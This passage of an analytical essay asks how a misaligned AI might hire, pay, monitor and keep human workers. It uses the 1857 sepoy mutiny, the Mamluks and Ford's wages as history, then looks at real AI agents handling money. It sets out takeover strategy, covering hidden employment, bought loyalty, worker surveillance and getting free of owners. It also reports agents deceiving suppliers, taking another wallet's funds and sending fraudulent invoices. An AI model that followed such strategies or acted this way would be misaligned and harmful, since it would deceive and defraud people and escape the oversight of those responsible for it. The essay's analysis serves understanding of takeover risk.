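| Bengal regular infantry | 7 rupees a month | About 56 percent mutinied and 9 percent stayed loyal; the British disarmed or disbanded the rest |
| Six local regiments in Bengal, mostly Sikh or Gurkha | Same scale | About 9 percent mutinied |
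| Bombay infantry | 7 rupees a month | A handful of mutinies |
| Madras infantry | 7 rupees a month | No mutinies |

Pay alone cannot explain these differences. The Madras and Bombay armies had more reason to complain about pay than the Bengal army did. When the Company put all three armies on the same pay scale in 1837, ordinary soldiers in Madras and Bombay lost part of their field allowance, while those in Bengal did not. Soldiers still resented the loss twenty years later, when the 8th Light Cavalry, a regiment from outside the Bengal army, refused to sail to Bengal to fight the mutineers.

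The three armies differed most clearly in recruitment. Madras let no single community dominate its army, and Bombay deliberately took men of lower caste. Bombay also hired many men from the same part of northern India as the Bengal army, so recruiting from that region does not by itself explain the Bengal mutiny. But in Bengal, soldiers from a few castes and districts had come close to controlling who could join. They had a privilege to defend, and their family and village ties helped rumors and plans spread between regiments.

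An AI that hired scattered strangers would be less exposed to this, but it could not scatter all of its workers. The chip technicians in Taiwan, whom Lee mentioned as hard to replace, are also concentrated in one place and industry, which would make it easier for them to act together.

### Religion, pay and the other causes

The immediate dispute was over cartridges for the new Enfield rifle. Soldiers had to bite them open, and word spread that the grease on them contained cow fat, forbidden to Hindus, and pig fat, forbidden to Muslims. Many sepoys believed that the British meant to destroy their caste and make them Christians. Most twentieth-century historians treat this fear, which had nothing to do with pay, as the main cause of the mutiny.

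Some grievances were plainly about pay, including the stagnant wage and the loss of extra allowances in Sind and then, in 1849, in the Punjab. In 1856 Henry Lawrence, a senior British official, wrote that most mutinies arose from doubts about the government's intentions on pay.

An order of August 1856 changed the terms of employment in the Bengal army by requiring all new recruits to serve overseas if told to. Until then its soldiers had gone abroad only as volunteers, and many Hindus believed that a sea voyage could make them lose their caste. The order did not apply to men already serving. Eric Stokes, one of the historians whom David discusses, thought these men objected because an army that could send its soldiers anywhere could recruit from any group, which threatened their near monopoly on army jobs.

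The Company also annexed Awadh, where most of its Bengal infantry came from, in 1856. Soldiers lost the special privileges they had there as the Company's servants, and their families lived through the king's removal and disputes over land, none of which a raise would have reversed.

David argues that conditions of service were the main cause of the mutiny and that leading mutineers used the cartridges as a pretext. Mutineers usually headed for the local treasury first, and they often guarded the money until they could hand it to a new ruler. Many regiments kept their organization and fought on under their Indian officers, and rebel leaders promised higher pay. David sees these men as changing employers. This evidence is suggestive, but any army needs money and officers to keep fighting, whatever its reasons. The mutineers also constantly invoked religion in their proclamations. David relies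 heavily, too, on what British officers told an official inquiry in 1858, and they may have found it easier to blame army regulations than British rule.

Even if David is right, conditions of service covered much more than wages. The highest-ranking Indian officer, often a man of about sixty, ranked below a newly arrived British teenager. Promotion depended mostly on seniority, so talented soldiers waited for decades. The Indian officers had the most to gain from a change of rulers, and in most of the regiments that mutinied they either helped plan the rising or soon took command of it.

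After the rising of 1857, the British took more care over soldiers' conditions and raised the pay of cavalrymen and Indian infantry officers, but an infantry private still earned seven rupees until 1895. Even so, no similar rising followed. The British also gave Indian officers more responsibility, increased the share of European troops to about one for every two Indians, and kept nearly all the artillery in European hands. They recruited more from the Punjab and Nepal, and kept different groups apart. Charles Wood, the minister for India in London, wanted each regiment to be "so alien that it would be ready to fire into" the next if that one mutinied. By the late 1870s most regiments were short of men, which a British commander blamed partly on the low pay, and low pay had also kept Jamaicans off the sugar estates.

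The century before 1857 is encouraging for an AI employer, because large numbers of people served a foreign master for money, most of them reliably for decades. But the Company's own hired soldiers led the rising of 1857, using the weapons and training it had given them, which is a warning to such an employer. The historian Christina Welsch argues that Company rule at times came close to rule by the army, which suggests how much power the Company had given its employees. Most of an AI's workers would not carry guns, but people who run its power plants could still do it serious harm.

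### The Mamluks, and what the Company had that an AI lacks

Discussions of AI takeover sometimes cite another army, the Mamluks of medieval Egypt. Egypt's sultans bought boys abroad, mostly Turkic, trained them for years as cavalrymen, converted them to Islam, then freed them and gave them income from land as a reward. In 1250 Mamluk officers killed a new sultan who had threatened to remove them, and Mamluks then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. The usual comparison treats the AI as the Mamluk, a capable servant who displaces the master who trained it, whereas in a comparison with the Company the AI would be the master and people would be its soldiers.

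The Mamluks began as slaves and the sepoys enlisted voluntarily, but both armies turned on the people they served. Only the Mamluks won, as they were the best troops in Egypt and no other force there was strong enough to stop them. The sepoys faced European regiments, Indian troops who stayed loyal to the Company, and reinforcements from Britain. Two cases are too few to show that pay made no difference, but the outcome seems to have depended more on who else was armed.

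The Company had three advantages that an AI would not automatically have. The first was its royal charter of 1600, which made it a legal person, so a recruit counting on a pension in thirty years knew who owed it to him.

The second was the British state. According to World History Encyclopedia, the Company hired whole regiments of the regular British Army. When the Company's own soldiers rebelled, Britain sent more troops, and the number of European troops in India rose from about 43,000 before the rebellion to 98,000 by 1859. Britain rescued the Company's conquests but took the government of India away from it in 1858.

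The third was the European troops already in India, who had little reason to join the mutineers. An AI might get similar protection from a friendly government or from people it had won over. It might also use armed robots, but an AI with enough robots to put down a revolt by its own workers would already depend on people much less than the Company did.

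## Ford's five-dollar day and the strikes that followed

Jamaica's planters tried to hire free workers cheaply, and the East India Company paid a little less than some rivals but more dependably. In January 1914, the carmaker Henry Ford doubled the pay of most of his workers, so his company is a better test of what an AI could get by paying generously.

An employer may want attendance, effort, silence and loyalty from its workers. Attendance means turning up and staying in the job, and effort means working hard while there. Silence means not organizing, complaining in public or telling outsiders what they know. Loyalty here means siding with the employer against their neighbors or fellow workers. An AI that hired people openly might need only attendance and effort. One that hid its role as the employer would also need silence from anyone who discovered it, and one that meant to seize power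 might also need some people's loyalty.

### Conditions in 1913

Ford's Detroit plant made 248,307 cars in 1913, about 25 times as many as five years earlier. The company had split the work into tasks that a new worker could learn in five or ten minutes, and was starting to install moving assembly lines. One laborer said that if he kept putting on nut number 86 for about 86 more days, he would be "Nut No. 86 in the Pontiac bughouse," meaning the asylum there.

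Raff and Summers (1986), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, report that about 50,000 men left Ford in 1913, when its workforce averaged 13,623. That is a turnover of 370 percent, in a city where 200 percent was common. Few formally resigned. Of those who left in March, 71 percent had missed five working days in a row. On an average day a tenth of the workforce was absent, so Ford had to put 1,300 or 1,400 substitutes on tasks they did not know.

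Ford had no trouble filling jobs, and the line of applicants at the gate had become a tourist sight. The old wage was high enough to attract workers but too low to keep them. The planters in Jamaica, by contrast, had struggled to get people to accept the work in the first place. In October 1913 Ford raised wages by 15 percent and stopped foremen from firing people at will. Turnover fell that month, then apparently rose sharply again in November and December.

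### The offer and its terms

On January 5, 1914, Ford announced that it would cut the working day from nine hours to eight and raise minimum daily pay from about $2.34 to $5 for workers who qualified. According to *The Five Dollar Day* (SUNY Press), the company called half of the five dollars "wages" and the other half "profits," and paid the profits only to workers whose efficiency and home life met its standards.

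The offer covered men over 22, and younger men who were married or supporting relatives. From that autumn, men also needed six months' service at Ford. A new Sociological Department sent 150 inspectors into workers' homes. A man could lose his profit share for heavy drinking, gambling, untidiness or failing to save, though he could recover it in full if he complied within thirty days. By the company's figures, 69 percent of the workforce qualified within six months and 87 percent after a year. These men were free to quit, but they let Ford supervise their lives outside the plant in exchange for the extra money.

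The company expected the plan to cost $10 million in its first year, about half of its projected profits. When the new pay began, some 12,000 men rushed the plant in near-zero cold, and the police turned a fire hose on them. Many left to change or dry their clothes and then came back.

### What Ford got for the money

Attendance improved most clearly. Turnover fell to 54 percent in 1914 and 16 percent in 1915, and daily absence fell from 10 percent in October 1913 to 2.5 percent a year later. A recession had reached Detroit by the spring of 1914, making workers generally more reluctant to quit. Raff thinks this could account for up to half of the fall in turnover between 1913 and 1914, in which case Ford's own policies would still have had a large effect.

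The company also increased daily production by 15 percent between 1913 and 1914 with about 14 percent fewer workers, so daily production per worker rose by roughly a third despite a shorter workday. Raff and Summers estimate from company records that productivity rose 40 to 70 percent. Profits rose from $27 million in 1913 to $32 million in 1914.

The wage's share of this extra output is harder to determine. Lower turnover saved little on training because the jobs were easy to learn. Raff and Summers put the saving at about 16 cents per worker per day, or 6 percent of the cost of the raise. The company was also changing its machinery and hired many more supervisors. A foreman named Klann remembered managers saying they wanted twice as much work for twice the wages, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines." The wage probably made the speedup easier to impose, since men who had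 fought to get into the plant were less likely to walk out over it.

### Why a higher wage can produce more work

An efficiency wage is a wage above what it takes to fill a job, which an employer pays because the extra money brings in more than it costs. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) model one way this can happen. The employer cannot see everything its workers do, and it fires anyone it catches shirking. If the job is no better than a worker's next best option, a worker who is fired loses nothing, so everyone shirks.

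In notation adapted from theirs, let $w$ be the weekly wage. As before, $c$ is the cost of effort and $\bar{u}$ is the outside option, which here is being out of work and looking for another job. Both are now per week. The employer catches shirkers at a rate $q$ per week. Workers also lose or leave their jobs for unrelated reasons, such as a move to another city, at a rate $b$, and they discount future income at a rate $r$.

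A worker who does the job properly is better off by $w - c - \bar{u}$ a week than he would be without it. Because the job may end anyway and later weeks count for less, keeping it is worth

$$\frac{w - c - \bar{u}}{r + b}$$

to him in total. Shirking saves him $c$ a week but puts that whole amount at risk at the rate $q$. He therefore works if

$$q \times \frac{w - c - \bar{u}}{r + b} \ge c,$$

which rearranges into the no-shirking condition:

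$$w \ge \bar{u} + c + \frac{c(r + b)}{q}.$$

The first two terms are what a free worker needs to accept the job. The third is the premium that keeps him from shirking.

Suppose the outside option is worth 10 a week and effort costs 2. Let $b$ be 0.019, so that a job lasts about a year on average, and $r$ be 0.001, or about 5 percent a year. If the employer takes 100 weeks on average to catch a shirker, $q$ is 0.01. The premium is then $2 \times 0.02 / 0.01 = 4$, and the employer has to pay $10 + 2 + 4 = 16$. The table shows how the premium shrinks as detection gets faster.

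| Average time to catch a shirker | $q$ | Premium | Wage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weeks | 0.01 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| 10 weeks | 0.1 | 0.40 | 12.40 |
| 1 week | 1 | 0.04 | 12.04 |

The threat of firing is also weaker when jobs are plentiful, because $\bar{u}$ is higher. The Detroit recession made jobs scarce, so Ford's five dollars gave workers a stronger incentive to keep theirs.

The model fits the sharp fall in absence and firings at Ford, but it doesn't easily explain why Ford raised the wage premium on the assembly line. A moving line makes a slow worker easy to spot, so the premium should have shrunk. Raff and Summers answer that a slow worker could now hold up everyone else on the line, which made shirking far more expensive for the company. Shapiro and Stiglitz likewise expect an employer to pay more where shirking does more damage. By this reasoning, an AI would pay its chip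 technicians well even if it watched them closely.

Raff later moved further from the efficiency-wage account. In *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (1988), he argued that the company was sharing its profits because its workers might otherwise have acted together against it. If he is right, Ford was paying for industrial peace more than for individual effort. An AI whose workers could stop a chip factory would have the same reason to pay them generously.

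### An employer that watches everyone

An AI that could watch every worker at once would be near the bottom row of the table. In the example, moving from the top row to the bottom would cut the wage bill by a quarter. Luna, an AI that manages a shop, already uses the shop's cameras.

But a worker who earns 12.04 is only 0.04 a week better off than if he quit, so the AI might get good effort and still have turnover as high as Ford's in 1913. That would matter little in a job that takes ten minutes to learn, but a great deal in one that takes years. The model also assumes that workers don't mind surveillance. If being watched bothers a worker as much as losing 1 a week, the bottom wage rises to 13.04. If it bothers him as much as losing 3.96 a week, watching him no longer saves money.

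In practice, monitoring has had much less effect than the model predicts. Scientific American's 2026 article *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes a 2025 review in which the psychologist Cornelius König found little sign that electronic monitoring improves performance. König thinks workers try harder for a while, then get used to being monitored and return to their routines. A 2022 analysis by the management researcher Daniel Ravid combined studies of more than 23,000 people and found no correlation between monitoring and performance, though monitoring tended to increase stress.

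Workers usually resist monitoring in petty ways, such as tapping a keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch. An AI would have more reason to worry about the findings of a 2020 study of truck drivers. Electronic monitoring made them less likely to exceed the legal limit on driving hours but more likely to crash, perhaps because they hurried to finish in time. A technician might likewise do what the cameras check but cut corners elsewhere.

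Some results favor monitoring. In a 2024 study of the freelance site Upwork, the output of top workers fell by nearly 20 percent after they were allowed, without explanation, to turn off the monitoring software. Output did not fall when workers were told this was a reward for good performance, so the effect depended partly on how they understood the change.

None of this refutes the no-shirking condition, in which $q$ is the chance of catching real shirking. Software that counts keystrokes may barely raise $q$. An AI that understood the work could raise it more, particularly if it also fired people for what it saw, but workers would have more reason to look for ways to evade the monitoring.

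### The unrest that pay did not prevent

By 1928 Ford's wages were no longer exceptional within the car industry, which as a whole paid almost 40 percent more than the rest of manufacturing. Maloney and Whatley (1995), in *Making the effort*, found that white married men in Detroit between the wars had better opportunities elsewhere and tended to avoid Ford or leave quickly. Paulson, in *Ford-UAW Contract*, reports that by the 1941 strike Ford claimed to pay 90 cents an hour, while General Motors and Chrysler averaged a dollar.

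The Depression brought mass layoffs. On March 7, 1932, at least 3,000 unemployed workers marched toward Ford's main plant, the Rouge, in neighboring Dearborn. They wanted Ford to rehire the unemployed, help with health care and winter fuel, end racial discrimination in hiring, get rid of its company spies, and accept unions. Police and Ford guards opened fire, killing four marchers and fatally wounding a fifth. Ford could not use wages to keep these people quiet because it was no longer paying them. An AI that gradually replaced its workers with robots would also create a group of people it no longer paid.

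Workers at General Motors and Chrysler occupied their factories in the winter of 1936–37, and both companies recognized the United Automobile Workers (UAW) in 1937. That May, union organizers came to Ford's Rouge plant with leaflets calling for $8 for a six-hour day instead of $6 for eight hours. Men from Ford's Service Department, a security force that grew to about 3,000, beat them. According to an archived museum page, *Battle of the Overpass*, the men waiting at the gate included wrestlers, a boxer and the boss of a local gang. Ford blamed the violence on fear of a factory occupation, but the Sixth Circuit held the company responsible in *National Labor Relations Board v. Ford Motor Co* (1940). Most of the people who came to hand out leaflets were women, and the head of the Service Department had expected violence and done nothing to stop it.

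Days after the beating, foremen asked workers at the plant to sign a "Vote of Confidence" in Henry Ford's policies. Most signed, and those who refused had to give up their badge numbers. The company also fired union members, and the court ordered it to take back 23 of them. In a separate case, *Ford Motor Co* (1940), the National Labor Relations Board found that Ford had used servicemen to spy on union activity.

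On April 1, 1941, Ford fired the eight men on the union's grievance committee at the Rouge, and workers walked out without waiting for the union to call a strike. It was the first strike ever to shut the plant, according to TIME's *Showdown at Ford*. The Militant's *Ford Is Shut Down at Last* (1941), from a socialist weekly that openly backed the strikers, lists their demands:

- bargaining rights
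- a system of shop stewards, who would represent workers inside the plant
- full seniority rights
- an end to the spy system and the Service Department
- ten cents more an hour
- the return of all fired workers

Only one of the six demands was about pay, and it would have raised Ford's wages to the average at General Motors and Chrysler. Because Ford's wages had fallen behind, the strike is not evidence that high pay fails to prevent strikes. But the other demands suggest that a raise alone would not have settled it. Several were responses to the methods Ford had used to keep workers silent.

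The strike ended after ten days, when Ford agreed to an election. In May, 70 percent of the votes at the Rouge were for the UAW and 2.5 percent were for no union. Some workers had surely changed their minds since 1937, but the contrast with the Vote of Confidence suggests that many had signed it out of fear. An AI that watched its workers constantly could likewise mistake their silence for consent.

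Ford signed a contract in June that gave the union nearly everything it wanted. The company rehired about 4,000 people it had dismissed for union activity, and its servicemen now had to wear uniforms. Ford had lost a $10 million defense contract because of its labor record, and a 1935 federal law protected the right to organize. An AI that hired people under existing law would face similar pressure.

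### Whose loyalty Ford could buy

Ford came closest to winning a whole community's loyalty among Black workers in Detroit. Foote, Whatley and Wright (2003), in *Arbitraging a Discriminatory Labor Market*, found that Ford hired Black workers when similar firms would not and paid them about the same as white workers. As a result, the Black workers quit less often. Maloney and Whatley write that a Ford job was virtually the only chance for a young married Black man to earn enough for a family, and that keeping it took extra effort. Because these men had such poor alternatives, their $\bar{u}$ in the no-shirking condition was low, and an ordinary wage had the effect of a high one.

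This gratitude was of some political use to the company. Jacobin's *How the UAW Broke Ford's Stranglehold Over Black Detroit* (2023) describes Black workers in the early twentieth century as strongly loyal to Ford. Rise Up Detroit's *Organized Labor and Radical Politics* adds that white workers' racism had also given Black migrants little reason to join unions. When the strike began, between 1,000 and 2,500 Black workers whom the company had recruited stayed in the plant to help the Service Department. They were siding with an employer that had hired them, against white workers who had often shut them out, so they were not quite betraying their own community. Some left when the NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organization, urged them to. Thousands of other Black workers joined the union during the strike.

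Ford's Service Department shows that some people would hurt their fellow workers for money. It had about 3,000 men, roughly one for every 27 Ford employees. It helped keep the union out of Ford for four years after General Motors and Chrysler had recognized it, but in April 1941 the department faced 50,000 picketers.

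## Truth Terminal and other AI systems that came by money

An AI would need money to hire people. The best-known AI to have come into a fortune is Truth Terminal, a chatbot whose admirers sent it cryptocurrency. The cryptocurrency was worth tens of millions of dollars at one point, but a person still controls it.

### A chatbot's fortune

In 2024 Andy Ayrey, a researcher and artist, had two copies of Anthropic's Claude talk to each other without a human taking part. According to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, they fixed on a notorious shock image from the early internet and wrote a mock scripture about it, the "Gospel of Goatse." Ayrey then trained a new chatbot on more than 500 pages of this and similar material and connected it to an X account. The chatbot posted that it wanted money to write a book, set up a laboratory in a forest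 and buy its own servers.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had been following the account for fun, and in July 2024 he sent it $50,000 in bitcoin (Arkham, 2024). When he asked where to send the money, the chatbot made up an address, and anything sent there would have been lost for good. Ayrey created a real wallet and corrected the post. The chatbot's first purchase was access to an image generator, for which it paid Ayrey $1,000.

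That October somebody launched a joke cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, got another wallet address from the chatbot and sent it nearly two million tokens. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* reports that less than two weeks later the total supply of GOAT was worth more than $800 million. There are about a billion tokens, so the gift was worth roughly $1.6 million on paper. Traders watched the wallet, so other people sent it their own tokens to publicize them. The wallet soon held more than 300 kinds of token, most of them worth nothing.

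MDZ puts the whole fortune at $66 million, presumably at prices near the peak. Nobody seems to have published a valuation for late 2026. Any such figure would be hard to interpret, because selling enough tokens to raise that much would push the price down. Ayrey faced this problem with Fartcoin, another joke currency that people had donated. He sold most of it privately to avoid crashing the market and kept more than $7.4 million worth, according to Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*. Ayrey says in Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that the buyer had to agree to hold the tokens responsibly.

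### Influencing money and spending it

Truth Terminal has clearly influenced what people do with their money. Without its posts, Andreessen would have sent nothing and GOAT would not exist. It is less clear whether Truth Terminal can spend money unaided. MDZ writes that Ayrey connected the bitcoin wallet to the chatbot's system, but also that the chatbot cannot spend any of its millions. According to IQ.wiki, Ayrey has said that he manages the wallet and will pass it to a legal entity.

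A simple test is whether the AI could still spend the money if every person involved did nothing. An AI that passes could pay an electrician itself. Truth Terminal apparently could not move its tokens, so it would have to persuade Ayrey to hire the electrician, and Ayrey could ask what the wiring was for.

Ayrey might agree to Truth Terminal's requests. In October 2024 he described the project, perhaps half in jest, as a misaligned language model that uses humor and charisma to persuade a human to build tools for it. An AI with a sympathetic owner may get most of what it asks for, but it has to ask each time, and the owner can change his mind.

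### Budgets that people hand over

Many AI agents have far less money than Truth Terminal but more freedom to spend it, because a company has given them a budget. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the payments company Ant International introduced a business account that lets agents move money under permissions set in advance. Within those permissions an agent passes the test above, since nobody has to approve each payment.

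Luna, the shop manager with the cameras, got $100,000 and a corporate card from its operator, Andon Labs, according to Observer. Andon Labs studies AI safety by giving AI systems businesses to run. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna was down $62,000 four months after the shop opened.

An AI can get money most quickly by being given a budget, because it doesn't have to earn any. A misaligned AI trying to hire people might do best as a trusted purchasing agent at a large company. But a budget comes with a stated purpose and an owner who expects results. Luna kept its job despite losing $62,000 only because Andon Labs was paying to find out what would happen.

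### Earning money from a fridge

Anthropic and Andon Labs tested whether an AI could make money running a small shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in early 2025, when a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran the shop from a refrigerator and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

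Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines had taken in more than $14,000, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent that agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit.

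Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that weeks with a loss largely disappeared in the second phase. Claudius now ran on newer models and could see what it had paid for each item. One of the most useful changes was requiring it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also gave it an AI boss, which was less useful. The boss approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

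Claudius could collect payments but not make them, because Anthropic withheld a payment tool so that a person would have to see every purchase first. By the test above, Claudius had earned money that it could not spend.

It also had unusually friendly customers, most of whom worked for the company that had made it. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal were less friendly. In their newsroom, the agent started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

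By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that people could run the office vending machine much better than the AI did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes him as saying that the simpler the business, the better AI does. Petersson has a stake in the result, but Observer also reports that the vending business became profitable. The sums were still tiny; in one message from the second phase, the AI boss reported $2,649 in revenue for the quarter so far.

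### Simulated profits and real losses

AI systems have made their largest business profits in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, haggles by email, stocks the machine and sets prices, and its score is the bank balance at the end. Some suppliers try to cheat it and others go out of business. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, about 31 times what it started with. The best score has risen by roughly $800 a month.

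Some of this success might not carry over to a real business. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, kept goods it had not paid for, but a real supplier would demand payment and might sue.

The simulation can also underrate a model. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it remembered reading the paper about the benchmark and suspected throughout the simulated year that it was being tested. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, and its orders were too small to get wholesale prices.

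Two experiments in 2026 used real money and real strangers. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven agents a computer and a checking account with $300, and told them to make as much money as they could. After 72 hours they had sent 2,797 emails and sold nothing, and their only revenue was $5 that one agent had paid itself. They had spent about $360 of their combined $2,100, and running the models had cost Bottleneck Labs another $2,800.

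The models in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* did somewhat better. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Fable's included one that sold same-day funeral programs and one that wrote energy reports for builders. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the businesses made 12 sales worth $826 in just over three days. All 15 lost money, for a total of $2,742 before computing costs. Fable made 11 of the sales. Astra lost the least because it did little to win business. It spent little on advertising, asked for human help 21 times and turned paying customers away.

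These results differ sharply from those in Vending-Bench, though three days is very short for a new business. In the simulation, customers come to the machine on their own, and the model has to buy stock cheaply and set sensible prices. In the real experiments, the agents had to find customers and win their trust, which most new human businesses also find hard. At $20 an hour, $826 would have paid one person for about a week if the businesses had had no other costs.

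### Freelance work

An AI might instead do paid work for clients who already know what they want. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable scored 41.3 percent in November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

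That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months. It's probably the strongest evidence that AI systems will be able to earn their own money, because people already pay for this kind of work. But the index only measures the quality of the work, and no client paid the agents for it. A freelancer also has to win jobs, and would soon struggle to find new clients after disappointing more than half of them.

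The agents in the Bottleneck Labs experiment had this problem. One offered to rewrite résumés and another to audit software, both of which current models can do reasonably well, but nobody paid either of them. The résumé agent collected hundreds of job seekers' addresses from a public forum and wrote to them so often that one started a thread to complain. The auditing agent persuaded a programmer to recommend it publicly in return for a free audit.

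If a client had paid, the money would have gone to whoever held the account. An AI that freelances therefore needs a person or company to receive its pay, and the recipient can keep it.

### Trading

Karnofsky imagined AI copies making money in financial markets. A trading AI wouldn't need to find or please customers, but it would have to outperform other traders, many of whom also use AI.

Truth Terminal's fortune grew because people gave it tokens and other people bid up the price, not because it traded well. It did not choose the tokens, and Ayrey handled the big sale.

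Claudius nearly traded onion futures by accident. An employee asked it to fix a price in January for a large amount of onions, and the AI boss proposed 65 cents a pound for 400 pounds, with the two sides settling the difference if the market price moved. The boss apologized and canceled the plan only after another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

### Theft and fraud

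A misaligned AI might also steal money. Jones (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet’s Sepolia Test Funds*, reports that an OpenAI research model ran out of money and used funds from somebody else's wallet without permission. The funds were on a test version of the Ethereum network, where coins have no value, so nobody lost anything. Still, the model took what it needed to finish its task, which is roughly what people worry about.

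In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, the auditing agent ran on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. After its email provider blocked it, the agent sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they had not ordered and it had not done. It considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was a legitimate way to sell. The résumé agent, which ran on Grok 4.5, sent another $81 in invoices. Bottleneck Labs voided all the invoices, and nobody paid.

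An AI that stole money would need neither an owner's trust nor customers. But the victim would have a reason to look for the money, and each week's wages would give investigators more payments to trace.

### Whose money it is

The table sets out what each route has yielded in real money and who owned it.

| Route | Real money so far | Legal owner | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | $50,000 in bitcoin, plus tokens that MDZ valued at $66 million | Probably Ayrey, until a legal entity takes over | Create the wallet, arrange sales |
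| Entrusted budget | $100,000 for Luna, none of it earned | The company that provides it | Open the account, set limits |
| Vending machines | More than $14,000 in sales by August 2025, with profits only later | The companies behind the machines | Approve purchases, restock |
| Online businesses | $826 in sales, at a loss | Andon Labs | Put up the money, open the accounts |
| Freelance work | Nothing in these tests | The account holder, if a client pays | Receive the pay |
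| Trading | Nothing from an AI's own trades in these cases | The account holder | Stop an illegal contract |
| Theft and fraud | Nothing | The victim | Void the invoices |

All of these owners are people or companies. A skeptic could reasonably say that no AI in the table has any money. Ayrey and Andon Labs do, and either could stop paying tomorrow. On this view, an AI that "hires" a painter is only choosing how to spend its owner's money, much as an office manager does.

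This is correct about the law, but a painter who gets paid doesn't need to know who owns the money. Hiring depends on who can send the payment and how long the owner takes to object. The Jagat Seths controlled the Nawab of Bengal's mint, and they helped to overthrow him. Similarly, an office manager who can make payments can do a good deal of damage before the accounts are due.

An owner can be slow to stop an agent even while watching it. Bottleneck Labs recorded every message and every step of its agents' reasoning, but it halted the auditing agent only after strangers complained about spam. Until then, the agent had been spending and billing in the company's name. The experiment lasted three days, and the agent was bad at making money. A more capable agent that kept its customers happy would give nobody a reason to complain.

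Owners also have power over an AI because somebody has to pay for its computing. The developer Sigil Wen says he has removed this dependence too, by building an AI that earns what it costs to run and copies itself without human help. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded that lengthening the distance between people and AI is bad for the world. Buterin also points out that such an AI is not really independent, because it runs on models that belong to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

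Those companies could cut it off if they knew what it was doing. An AI that ran a downloadable model on rented machines would not depend on them, but it would have to cover the rent before it could pay anyone a wage. The seven agents at Bottleneck Labs each cost about $130 a day in computing and earned nothing, so for now an AI like them needs an owner willing to lose money.

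## Manfred and the law on accounts held by an AI

In those cases, the money belonged to people or companies, who could in principle take it back. An apparent exception came in May 2026, when ClawBank, a small American firm, announced that an AI agent named Manfred had founded its own company and opened a bank account in the company's name. If Manfred owned the money in that account, it could hire people without anybody's permission.

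### What ClawBank announced

ClawBank sells AI agents access to financial services. Its founder, the developer Justice Conder, said that on May 1 Manfred filled in a form on the website of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, and within seconds received an employer identification number, the tax number that a business needs to hire staff. He said Manfred then opened a federally insured bank account and set up a crypto wallet.

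*ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) quotes Conder as saying that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had previously "autonomously initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation." Manfred, named after the hero of Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, posted on X, "I do not need permission to exist. I am the precedent." Conder said that Manfred could already move money between its bank account and more than 30 cryptocurrencies. It could not yet trade them on its own, but he hoped it would by the end of the month.

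The news outlet CoinDesk reported the story, and most later accounts rely on its report and on Conder's statement. None of them names the bank or reproduces the paperwork. ClawBank also had something to sell. According to Redwerk's *Responsibility Gap* (2026), customers can now buy a company from ClawBank with an agent as its operator. ZippFeed lists a cryptocurrency under ClawBank's name and adds that ClawBank only coordinates these services and leaves the regulated ones to other firms, so another institution presumably decided to open Manfred's account.

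In July, ClawBank said that two of its agents, each with a company, had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian* quotes Conder saying he gave them a single goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something.

### Who signed for Manfred

Reports on Manfred's paperwork contradict one another. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) reports that no human signed the founding documents. Claw Times (2026) writes that a human has to co-sign the first filing, but that the company belongs to the agent. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* (2026) names Conder as the company's legal guarantor.

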